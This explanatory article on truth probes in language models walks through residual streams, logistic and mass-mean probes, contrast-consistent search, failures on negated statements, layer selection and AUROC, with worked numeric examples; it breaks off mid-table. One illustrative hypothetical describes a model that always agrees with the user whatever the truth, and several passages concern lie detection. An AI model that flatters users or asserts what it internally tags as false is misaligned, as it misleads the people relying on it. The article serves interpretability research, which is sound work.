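# Tracking truth-related representations through the layers of a language model

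## What does it mean to look for truth in each layer of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers. Researchers have searched these layers for signs that a model separates true statements from false ones. Their usual tool is a truth probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the model at one layer to predict whether a statement is true. Other methods follow the computation through every layer. The two approaches can disagree, partly because a single layer holds a partly computed result, and partly because "truth" has several meanings when applied to a language model.

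### One sentence through a transformer

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a dataset of sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" from a list of world cities, pairing each city once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use the Paris sentence as the example of their simplest task in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

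The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If each word counts as one token, the sentence has eight: "The", "city", "of", "Paris", "is", "in", "France" and the period. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, the token's embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model Poulis and colleagues study, this list has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers then process it.

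From here on, each of the eight token positions has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. A hidden state is the value of the stream at one position after one layer.

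A layer does its work in two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. At the position of "France", attention assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of (transformed) vectors from those positions, and adds the mix to the stream at "France". If "Paris" gets a large weight, information about Paris now sits at the position of "France". The second step is a feed-forward network, often abbreviated MLP, which works on each position separately. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) sets the two steps out as a pair of equations. For position i, with h(l) as the hidden state after layer l:

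a_i = h_i(l) + Attention(h_1(l), ..., h_i(l))

h_i(l+1) = a_i + MLP(a_i)

Most papers fold both steps into one function f and drop the position:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

The short form omits f's dependence on earlier positions, but it shows that each layer adds its output to the hidden state. After 32 layers, the final hidden state is the embedding plus the sum of the 32 layer outputs. For the eight-token Paris sentence, the model computes 8 × 32 = 256 hidden states after the embeddings, or just over a million numbers. A probe on one token at one layer uses 4,096 of them.

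After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state (layer normalization) and multiplies it by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If "TRUE" scores two points above "FALSE", it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, so the split between those two tokens alone is 88% to 12%.

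The output step runs at every position. At "in", a good model gives "France" a high probability. At the period, the model scores words that might come next, perhaps "It" or "The", and these scores don't show whether the sentence is true. An experimenter who wants the model's verdict has to ask for it. In some experiments, Marks and Tegmark do this by adding "This statement is:" and comparing the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE".

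The single-stream equation still describes the standard design. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it the backbone of modern language models in *GHC*, although that paper belongs to a line of research that runs several residual streams in parallel and lets the model learn how to mix them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of large models with a widened stream of this kind. In such a model, "the hidden state" at a position is a set of vectors, so anyone who trains a probe must first decide which to use or how to combine them.

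### Why researchers read the last token

In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "Paris" depends only on "The city of Paris", so it is the same whether the sentence goes on to name France or Australia, and no probe at that position could distinguish the true sentence from the false one. The claim is first complete at "France", one step before the period.

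Another advantage of the period is that every statement in the dataset ends with it, so a difference between two hidden states at that position cannot come from the identity of the token itself. The final word varies between statements, so a classifier trained on its hidden states might learn to separate "France" from "China" rather than true statements from false ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add an argument from the design of the network. The prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's hidden state at the last position, so the model must have moved all the information relevant to that prediction there by then. But if the truth of the sentence makes no difference to the prediction, the design doesn't force the model to gather information about it at the last token. Poulis and colleagues, who use only the final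 token, accordingly leave open the possibility that truth is represented elsewhere in the network in a more distributed form.

When a model answers a question, the natural place to look for truth is the last token of its answer, because the question alone contains no claim that could be true or false.

### Four things that go by the name of truth

The simplest definition of truth is agreement with the label in the dataset, and Poulis and colleagues use it. Someone with an atlas labels "The city of Paris is in France" true and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" false, without consulting the model. Marks and Tegmark restrict truth to the factuality of simple declarative statements. Under their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" contains a right answer but has no truth value. They don't try to separate true statements from widely believed ones, which would be nearly impossible for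 uncontroversial facts. They do, however, distinguish truth from probable wording. For example, "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false.

Truth can also mean what the model represents about the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and that helps determine the output. The tag can be wrong, since a model trained on bad data might tag "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that truth probes may detect this internal tag rather than whether the statement is true.

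The model's output can differ from both the label and the model's internal tag. *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts what it internally treats as true. Suppose the badly trained model is given the Chicago sentence, told to give the wrong verdict, and outputs "FALSE". This output contradicts the model's internal tag and matches the label only because the two errors cancel. A mismatch between tag and output need not involve deception. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) sorts such mismatches into several kinds, and in some of them different routes through the network produce different results.

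Finally, answer correctness concerns text that the model itself has produced. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 197 for 14 × 14, which is 196. When a follow-up question asks whether the answer is correct, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86, so its self-judgement endorses a wrong answer. A model can also reject a right answer. Correctness and self-judgement usually agree, so a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones may have learned to detect either of them. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) points out that a model can also encode which answer is right and still generate a wrong one.

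In the rest of this discussion, "statement truth" means the true-or-false label of a sentence given to the model, and "answer correctness" means whether the model's own answer is right.

### Three questions about a layer

Once the label is fixed, we can ask three questions about a single layer, say layer 12 of 32. The first is whether truth is decodable there, meaning that a classifier can recover the label from the hidden state. Truth probes test this. The second is whether the model would already produce the true answer if it stopped at that layer and went straight to the output step, which is tested with methods known as lenses. The third is whether the final output depends on what the layer holds. Testing this requires an intervention, such as activation patching, in which the experimenter changes the hidden state and sees whether the output changes.

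A probe can recover a value from a layer even when that value has no effect on the model's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes in three digits and outputs their sum. It computes three internal values: the sum of the first two digits, the sum of all three, and the third digit alone. It then multiplies these by the output weights 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. For the digits 3, 4 and 5, the internal values are 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. A probe on the first internal value always recovers the sum of the first two digits, but replacing that 7 with 100 leaves the output at 12 because its weight is zero.

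The same thing can happen with truth. Imagine a model whose hidden state at the last token has only two entries, t and v. The first, t, is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The output step uses only v. The score of "TRUE" minus the score of "FALSE" is 2v. After the middle layer, v is still 0. The last layer then adds t to v in model A, but in model B it adds 1 to v regardless of t, as it might in a model that always agrees with the user.

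| Question about the middle layer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe decode the truth? | Yes, from t | Yes, from t |
| Would this layer already output the true answer? | No, the scores tie | No, the scores tie |
| Does the output depend on the decoded value? | Yes | No |

For the Paris sentence, both models go from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and both output "TRUE" with the 88% computed earlier. Their hidden states are identical at each of these layers, so we can't tell the models apart by reading them on this sentence. If we flip t to −1 by hand after the middle layer, only model A changes its answer.

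Real networks have thousands of dimensions, so a probe has many more chances to find something that merely correlates with truth in its training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing should serve only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses, and that interventions or other methods should confirm them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes. For truth probes in particular, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, argue that only intervention, not inspection of the probe's weights, can show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Herrmann and Levinstein go further and include "use" in their concept of belief, as a condition that a belief-like representation must meet alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

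Decoding can still be useful despite these limits. Someone who only wants to detect false statements may not care whether the model uses the decoded signal, as long as the signal is reliable.

### AUROC, the usual score for a detector

A probe gives each statement a score, and most researchers evaluate these scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

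Let true statements be the positive examples, and suppose that a probe gives these four scores:

| Statement | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | True | 0.9 |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | True | 0.4 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | False | 0.6 |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | False | 0.2 |

There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to pair a true statement with a false one. Paris beats both Chicago and Hanoi. Tokyo beats Hanoi but loses to Chicago. The probe orders three pairs of four correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half.)

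Accuracy can be quite different from AUROC. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets Paris and Hanoi right and Tokyo and Chicago wrong, for an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. Moving the cut-off to 0.3 raises accuracy to 75%. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off because it uses only the order of the scores. This makes it convenient for comparing layers, but even when AUROC is high, a cut-off chosen on one dataset may not work on another.

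Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value near 0 means that the detector separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them in reverse. This can happen when a probe learns a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and is tested on another where the feature correlates with falsehood.

### Why depth matters

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) treat each layer as a small update to a provisional prediction of the next token. On this view, a hidden state from layer 12 is an intermediate result, with 20 layers still to run. For the Paris sentence, the model has to combine "Paris" and "France" and retrieve a fact about geography from its weights before any layer can hold the result of comparing them. A probe may therefore fail at layer 3 only because the model hasn't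 finished these steps, and a probe that succeeds there may have found something cruder than truth, such as a loose association between the two names.

Elhage and colleagues write that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, because layers add to the stream. They report hints that some components do remove information by adding the negative of what is already there. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a mathematical note, points out that adding a vector v to the stream at one layer does not simply shift the final hidden state by v, because every later layer takes the altered stream as input and responds to it non-linearly. For the same reason, the architecture does not guarantee that a middle layer's hidden state makes sense when fed to the output step.

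There is still a case for probing only one layer. Given the weights, the hidden states at one layer, taken across all positions, determine everything that the later layers compute. In that strict sense, later layers add no new information about the input, though they change how easily a simple classifier can extract it. If the layers mostly preserve what earlier ones wrote, a probe on one well-chosen late layer should find almost everything that probes on all the layers could. Studying the trajectory, the sequence of hidden states from first layer to last, is worth the extra effort only if later layers erase or disguise a truth signal that was easy to read before, or if how the signal changes is itself informative.

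## How does a truth probe read one layer, and how is that layer chosen?

To build a truth probe, a researcher needs labelled statements, access to the model's hidden states, a choice of layer, and a rule that turns a hidden state into a score for how likely the statement is to be true.

### Training and testing a probe

The researcher runs each labelled statement through the model and saves the hidden state at the last token after the chosen layer, say layer 12. In Llama-3.1-8B, this hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each list is labelled 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The researcher then fits the probe to some of these lists, keeping the language model's weights fixed, and measures the probe's accuracy or AUROC on the others. Marks and Tegmark, for example, train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%.

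The held-out statements are essential because hidden states have so many entries. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights and an offset can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 4,097 or fewer statements, even if the labels are random, so high accuracy on the training statements shows very little. Held-out statements from a random split are still a fairly easy test, because they share their topic and wording with the training statements. Testing on a new topic or sentence form is harder.

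### The logistic probe and the mass-mean probe

The most common truth probe is logistic regression. It has one weight for each entry of the hidden state x, plus an offset b:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · x multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for the w and b that give the lowest average penalty over the training statements, where y is the label:

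−[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))]

The penalty for a true statement is 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.1. The weight vector w is the probe's truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark propose a simpler alternative that needs no search, the mass-mean probe. Its direction is the mean hidden state of the true statements minus the mean hidden state of the false ones:

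θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ · (x − m))

Here m is the centre of the data, which is the midpoint between the two means when the classes are the same size.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries. Two true statements have the hidden states (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (1, 0). The means are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so the direction is (2, 1) and the midpoint is (1.5, 1). A new statement has the hidden state (2, 1). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.5, 0), and the score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true, with a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

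Logistic regression finds a different direction, (1, 1), from the same four points. When a straight line can separate the classes perfectly, as it can here, logistic regression converges to the line with the widest margin. The two probes classify (2, 1) the same way but differ on (0, 3), which the mass-mean probe scores at −1 (false) and logistic regression classifies as true.

The disagreement illustrates Marks and Tegmark's reason for preferring the difference in means. Within each class, the two points differ by (1, −1), which could represent a feature unrelated to truth, such as topic. Logistic regression turns its direction until this feature no longer affects the score. The resulting boundary separates the classes well, but its direction may not be the one along which the model represents truth. The difference in means cancels the feature without turning the direction, as long as the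 feature is equally common among true and false statements.

The mass-mean probe can also correct for such features when the aim is accurate classification:

p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m))

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the data after subtracting each class's own mean. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which statements of the same class vary a lot. This is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. In the four-point example, Σ has no inverse because neither class varies along (1, 1). The standard fix is to add a small number to the diagonal of Σ. Adding 0.25 changes the direction from (2, 1) to (5, 4), and smaller additions bring it closer to (1, 1), the direction logistic regression finds. Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data, this method and logistic regression find exactly the same direction if both classes follow normal distributions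 with the same covariance. They multiply by the inverse only when the training and test statements come from the same dataset, because a new dataset may vary in other directions.

### The first truth probes

Before Marks and Tegmark, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". It subtracts the mean hidden state of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word, and then trains a linear probe to minimise:

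[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, but then the second term would be 0.25, so training pushes the probe towards confident outputs.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted to split evenly between the two options, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not. Several datasets concern the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story, so the averages cover more than factual truth. CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues score whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy, and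 no result can be below 50%.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe on statements labelled true or false. They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained the probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. They tried the probe on five layers in each of two 32-layer models. The best layer averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

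### The failure on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and tested them on negated statements. For example, they changed "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true. The table gives the accuracy of the Azaria and Mitchell probe on scientific facts. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

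| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with added training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

An accuracy of 37% is well below chance, so the probe was still picking up a signal, but that signal often led it to the wrong answer when the sentence contained "not". Even when the training data included negated examples, the probe did only a little better than chance.

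CCS did no better, with accuracies between 50% and 57%. Its loss was low, but a probe can reach zero loss by giving every affirmative sentence a 1 and every negated sentence a 0, whether or not they are true. At the last layer, the trained probe came close to doing this, with average outputs of 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later constructed further settings in which unsupervised probes found a prominent feature other than knowledge.

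Levinstein and Herrmann also argue more generally that a probe could score well on the usual tests by detecting something other than truth. Researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and nearly all such statements, if true, are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say. Better data can rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require statements whose labels are in doubt.

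### Marks and Tegmark's curated datasets

Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler, more controlled data. Besides the city sentences, they wrote statements about what Spanish words mean ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false) and statements that compare two numbers. They also negated the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

They also tried to remove clues other than truth. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the "and" sentences, each half is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, which makes the whole sentence true half the time. They added 10,000 non-factual texts that end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, to test whether a probe merely detects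 plausible wording.

The experiments used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, even though the two datasets differ in topic and sentence form. Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. Probes trained on the plausible and implausible texts did well on datasets where true statements were more probable than false ones, but worse than chance on some of the others. Plausibility alone therefore can't explain the truth probes' results. Mass-mean probes were about as accurate as the other kinds in the 13B and 70B models, but less accurate in the 7B model.

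In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the failure on negation came from the language models that Levinstein and Herrmann and others had studied, not the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. However, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Their results support the view that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but don't show that a probe trained without negation is reliable on negated statements.

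### A third label: "neither"

All these probes must label every statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a mistake because a model may have no information for or against a statement. They classify a statement as true for the model if support for it in the model's internal knowledge passes a threshold, false if support for its negation does, and "neither" if both fall short.

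Usually only a model's developer knows what is in its training data, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names that can't have appeared there, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They then trained three linear probes, each separating one label from the other two, and combined the scores into three probabilities. Their probe uses all the tokens in a statement and learns which ones carry the signal. Conformal prediction then returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. If the set has two labels, the prediction is uncertain.

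In tests on 16 models, ordinary two-label probes often confidently labeled the invented statements true or false, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had given them a way to abstain. The three-label probe was more accurate and generalized better to other topics. But the invented statements, which are labeled "neither", contain made-up words, so a probe could learn to detect strange names instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that more work is needed to validate using these statements to represent facts that a model doesn't know.

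They also found that the direction for "true" isn't the exact opposite of the direction for "false", and concluded that truth and falsehood don't lie on a single axis. The design of the probes could explain part of this result. Suppose the true statements centre on (1, 0), the false ones on (−1, 0) and the "neither" ones on (0, 3). The true and false means are exact opposites on the horizontal axis. But the mean of the true statements minus the mean of all the others is (1.5, −1.5), and the same calculation for the false statements gives (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are perpendicular only because each probe also has to separate its class from "neither".

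### Ways to choose the layer

The easiest choice is a fixed layer. Burns and colleagues used the last one for simplicity, although they found middle layers sometimes worked better. Other researchers use the middle layer by default or, like Azaria and Mitchell, try a few candidates. A fixed rule needs no search, but the best layer varies between models. Of the five layers Azaria and Mitchell tried, the 20th was best for OPT-6.7B and the 16th for Llama-2-7B.

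Bao and colleagues choose the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Between-class variance measures how far apart the means of the true and false statements are, and within-class variance measures how spread out the statements are around their own class mean. In the four-point example, the squared distance is 1.25 from each class mean to the centre and 0.5 from each point to its class mean, so the ratio is 2.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaks at layer 12, counting from zero. For Llama-2-7B, the ratio peaks clearly only on the Spanish translations.

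The ratio requires labels but no trained probe. However, it counts all variation within a class, including variation that a probe could ignore. The four points have a ratio of only 2.5, yet a probe can separate the classes perfectly along the direction (1, 1), where neither class varies.

A more direct method is to train a probe at every layer and compare the probes on validation data, a set of labelled statements kept separate from both the training and the test data. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the training data into, say, five parts, trains on four, and validates on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each part has been used for validation once, then picks the layer with the best average result.

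Marks and Tegmark chose layer 15 for Llama-2-13B by using activation patching to find which hidden states affect the model's answer, rather than by measuring probe accuracy.

### Choosing a layer by intrinsic dimension

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, propose a criterion for choosing the layer without labels or a trained probe. It uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points actually varies. For example, points along a curved wire in a room have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one.

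Wang and colleagues estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension, d, from the distances between hidden states across a dataset. They divide each hidden state's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. The chance that this ratio exceeds a value r is r^(−d), so the median ratio is 2^(1/d). The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a line, but only 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions.

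When Wang and colleagues plotted this estimate of intrinsic dimension against depth, they usually saw one peak in the middle layers and another, often higher, near the output. They suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning and the late one reflects the wording details the model needs to predict the next token. Their criterion, the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), picks the layer at the first peak, skipping any peak that the estimate soon climbs steadily above.

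Suppose the estimates for layers 1 to 9 are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 15, 14, 12 and 16, and the rule looks three layers ahead. Layer 2 is a peak, but the estimate then rises steadily from 9 to 13, so the rule skips it. Layer 6 is the next peak. The estimate reaches 16 three layers later, but it first falls to 12, so the rule selects layer 6.

Wang and colleagues tested the criterion on answer correctness, using five question-answering datasets and two summarization datasets. At each layer, they trained a small neural network on the hidden state of the last generated token. The table shows the average test AUROC at the layer each criterion selected. Curvature measures how sharply a layer's hidden states turn from token to token, and the curvature criterion selects the layer where they turn least.

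| Model and task | FEPoID | Lowest validation loss | Highest intrinsic dimension | Lowest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, questions | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.684 | 0.697 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, questions | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.807 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.737 | 0.770 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, questions | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.724 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, questions | 0.706 | 0.711 | 0.648 | 0.702 |
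| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summaries | 0.608 | 0.591 | 0.600 | 0.571 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, summaries | 0.771 | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.741 |

On question answering, FEPoID and validation loss are nearly tied, and validation loss does better on the smallest model. FEPoID has a clearer lead on summaries, especially with Mistral. It is also faster, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared with 30 for validation loss, though the 30 seconds include training the probes. Training a probe requires labels anyway, so FEPoID has little practical advantage over validation loss on question answering. FEPoID also requires choosing how many layers to look ahead. Wang and colleagues used seven for most models and three for the smallest.

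Which token the probe reads can matter more than which good criterion is used to choose the layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself. When Wang and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the first sentence instead of at the last token, the average AUROC with FEPoID rose from 0.725 to 0.875.

### How choosing on test data inflates a score

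A researcher who tests a probe at all 32 layers and reports only the best result tends to overstate how well the probe works, because every test score is partly luck and the highest of 32 is likely to be a lucky one.

Suppose the probes at all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test set has 200 statements. Each probe's score then varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. If the 32 scores were independent, the highest would be about two standard deviations above average, or roughly 77%. With 10,000 test statements, it would be about 71%. In practice the highest score is inflated less than this, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and all the probes are tested on the same statements. Choosing the layer on validation data and using the test data only once, for the chosen layer, avoids this inflation.

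Wang and colleagues follow this procedure, with 1,000 validation examples for each question-answering dataset and a separate test set. They also report the layer that does best on the test data, but call it an "oracle" and use it only as a reference point. Azaria and Mitchell emphasise average accuracies of 71% and 83%, which come from whichever of five layers did best on the test topics themselves. Chance probably raised these figures only a little, because they compared just five layers on thousands of statements. They also published the results for all five.

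The best layer for one kind of statement may not be the best for another. In their other experiment, they tested the probes on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7B. The 20th-layer probe reached 60% accuracy and the 28th-layer probe 64%, although the 20th layer had been better on the original topics.

### Control tasks

A control task checks whether a probe's success could come from its flexibility. The researcher shuffles the labels so they are unrelated to the statements, then retrains the probe. The retrained probe should score about 50% on new statements. Its accuracy on the training statements shows how well it can memorise arbitrary labels.

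Azaria and Mitchell ran this test on the 20th layer of OPT-6.7B. Their probe reached a training accuracy of 86.4% with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the fit, so the hidden states must contain some pattern that correlates with the real labels.

Bao and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, then trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58 for the four kinds of probe, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The signal therefore depends on what the model learned in training, and the probe can't construct it from the words alone. Neither control shows that the signal represents truth, though, because a probe that detected only a loose association between city and country names could pass both.

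## At which layers does truth become readable, and when does the reading settle?

A layer sweep trains a separate probe at every layer and plots its AUROC against depth. The curve shows the layer where a simple classifier can first recover the label and the layer where it does so best. But high scores at both layer 5 and layer 25 don't mean the two probes detect the same thing, because each one learns its own direction. To find out when the reading settles, researchers also have to check when the direction stops changing from one layer to the next.

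The AUROC curve should start at 0.5 if every statement ends with a period, because before the first layer the hidden state at the last token is only that token's embedding, which is the same for true and false statements. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, checked this with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". With a final period, AUROC at the embeddings was 0.5. Without one, it averaged 0.534 over six small models, so the last word alone carried a little information about the label.

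### Facts early, arithmetic late

Poulis and colleagues ran sweeps on nine tasks in four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Six tasks (F0 to F5) use facts about cities, and three (A1 to A3) use arithmetic. Within each group, each task takes more steps to check than the one before. Half the statements in every task are true, and the false sums are off by 1 to 10 so that wrong answers don't stand out. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

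| Task | What the model has to check | When truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact: "The city of Paris is in France." | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| F1 | One negated fact: "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two city facts joined by "and" | Early to middle layers |
| F3 | A count over two cities: "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers |
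| F4 | A count over five cities | Late, with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Late |
| A1 | One operation: 37 + 15 = 52 | Late; AUROC is still about 0.65 at layer 12 |
| A2 | Two operations: (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |
| A3 | Three operations: (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so we would expect a delay for the harder tasks. To check the A3 example, the model has to work out 52 and 4, divide the first by the second, and compare the result with 13. F3 looks like a counting task but follows the curve of the simple facts, probably because the model can check two cities one at a time without counting. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the AUROC dropped, but it fell very little further with four and five. The difficulty therefore seems to come from counting rather than from the length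 of the list.

The late and weak curves could have other causes. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, and they didn't test whether the models could answer these questions. If a model can't do a three-step sum, no layer will hold the result, and a low AUROC then reflects a lack of ability instead of a hidden or non-linear representation. Vicidomini recommends checking that a model has an ability before studying how the model represents it.

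A signal can also be easy to read but make up only a small part of the hidden state. At layer 25, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance of the hidden states for F0 but only 1% for A1, although the probe separates true from false well in both tasks. This is a problem for anyone who chooses a layer by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. When Poulis and colleagues calculated this ratio, it peaked at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer was best.

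### The reversal on negated statements

At layer 4, the probe trained on F0 is almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. On the negated sentences of F1, its AUROC is close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so it almost always scores false sentences above true ones. Middle-layer probes trained on the same F0 sentences rank the negated sentences correctly.

The probe has therefore found a reliable signal, but its relation to truth reverses when the sentence contains "not". The signal may be whether the city and the country belong together. The names match in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. A probe that detects matching names would be right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one.

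Polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) can't produce the reversal alone, though Poulis and colleagues describe the early layers as mainly capturing it. A probe that detected only the word "not" would give all negated sentences about the same score, so its AUROC on them would be 0.5. The signal has to depend on the combination of truth and polarity, as a match between the names does.

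### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already proposed an explanation for the failure on negated statements. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the hidden states in models from the Llama and Gemma families. Along the general direction, t_G, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, true statements lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the opposite side if they are negated.

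Suppose at some layer the general signal has strength 1 and the polarity-dependent signal has strength 2. The affirmative statements then have coordinates (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so a probe trained on them learns the direction (1, 2). The last column gives this probe's score, the general coordinate plus twice the polarity-dependent one.

| Statement | General | Polarity-dependent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
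| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

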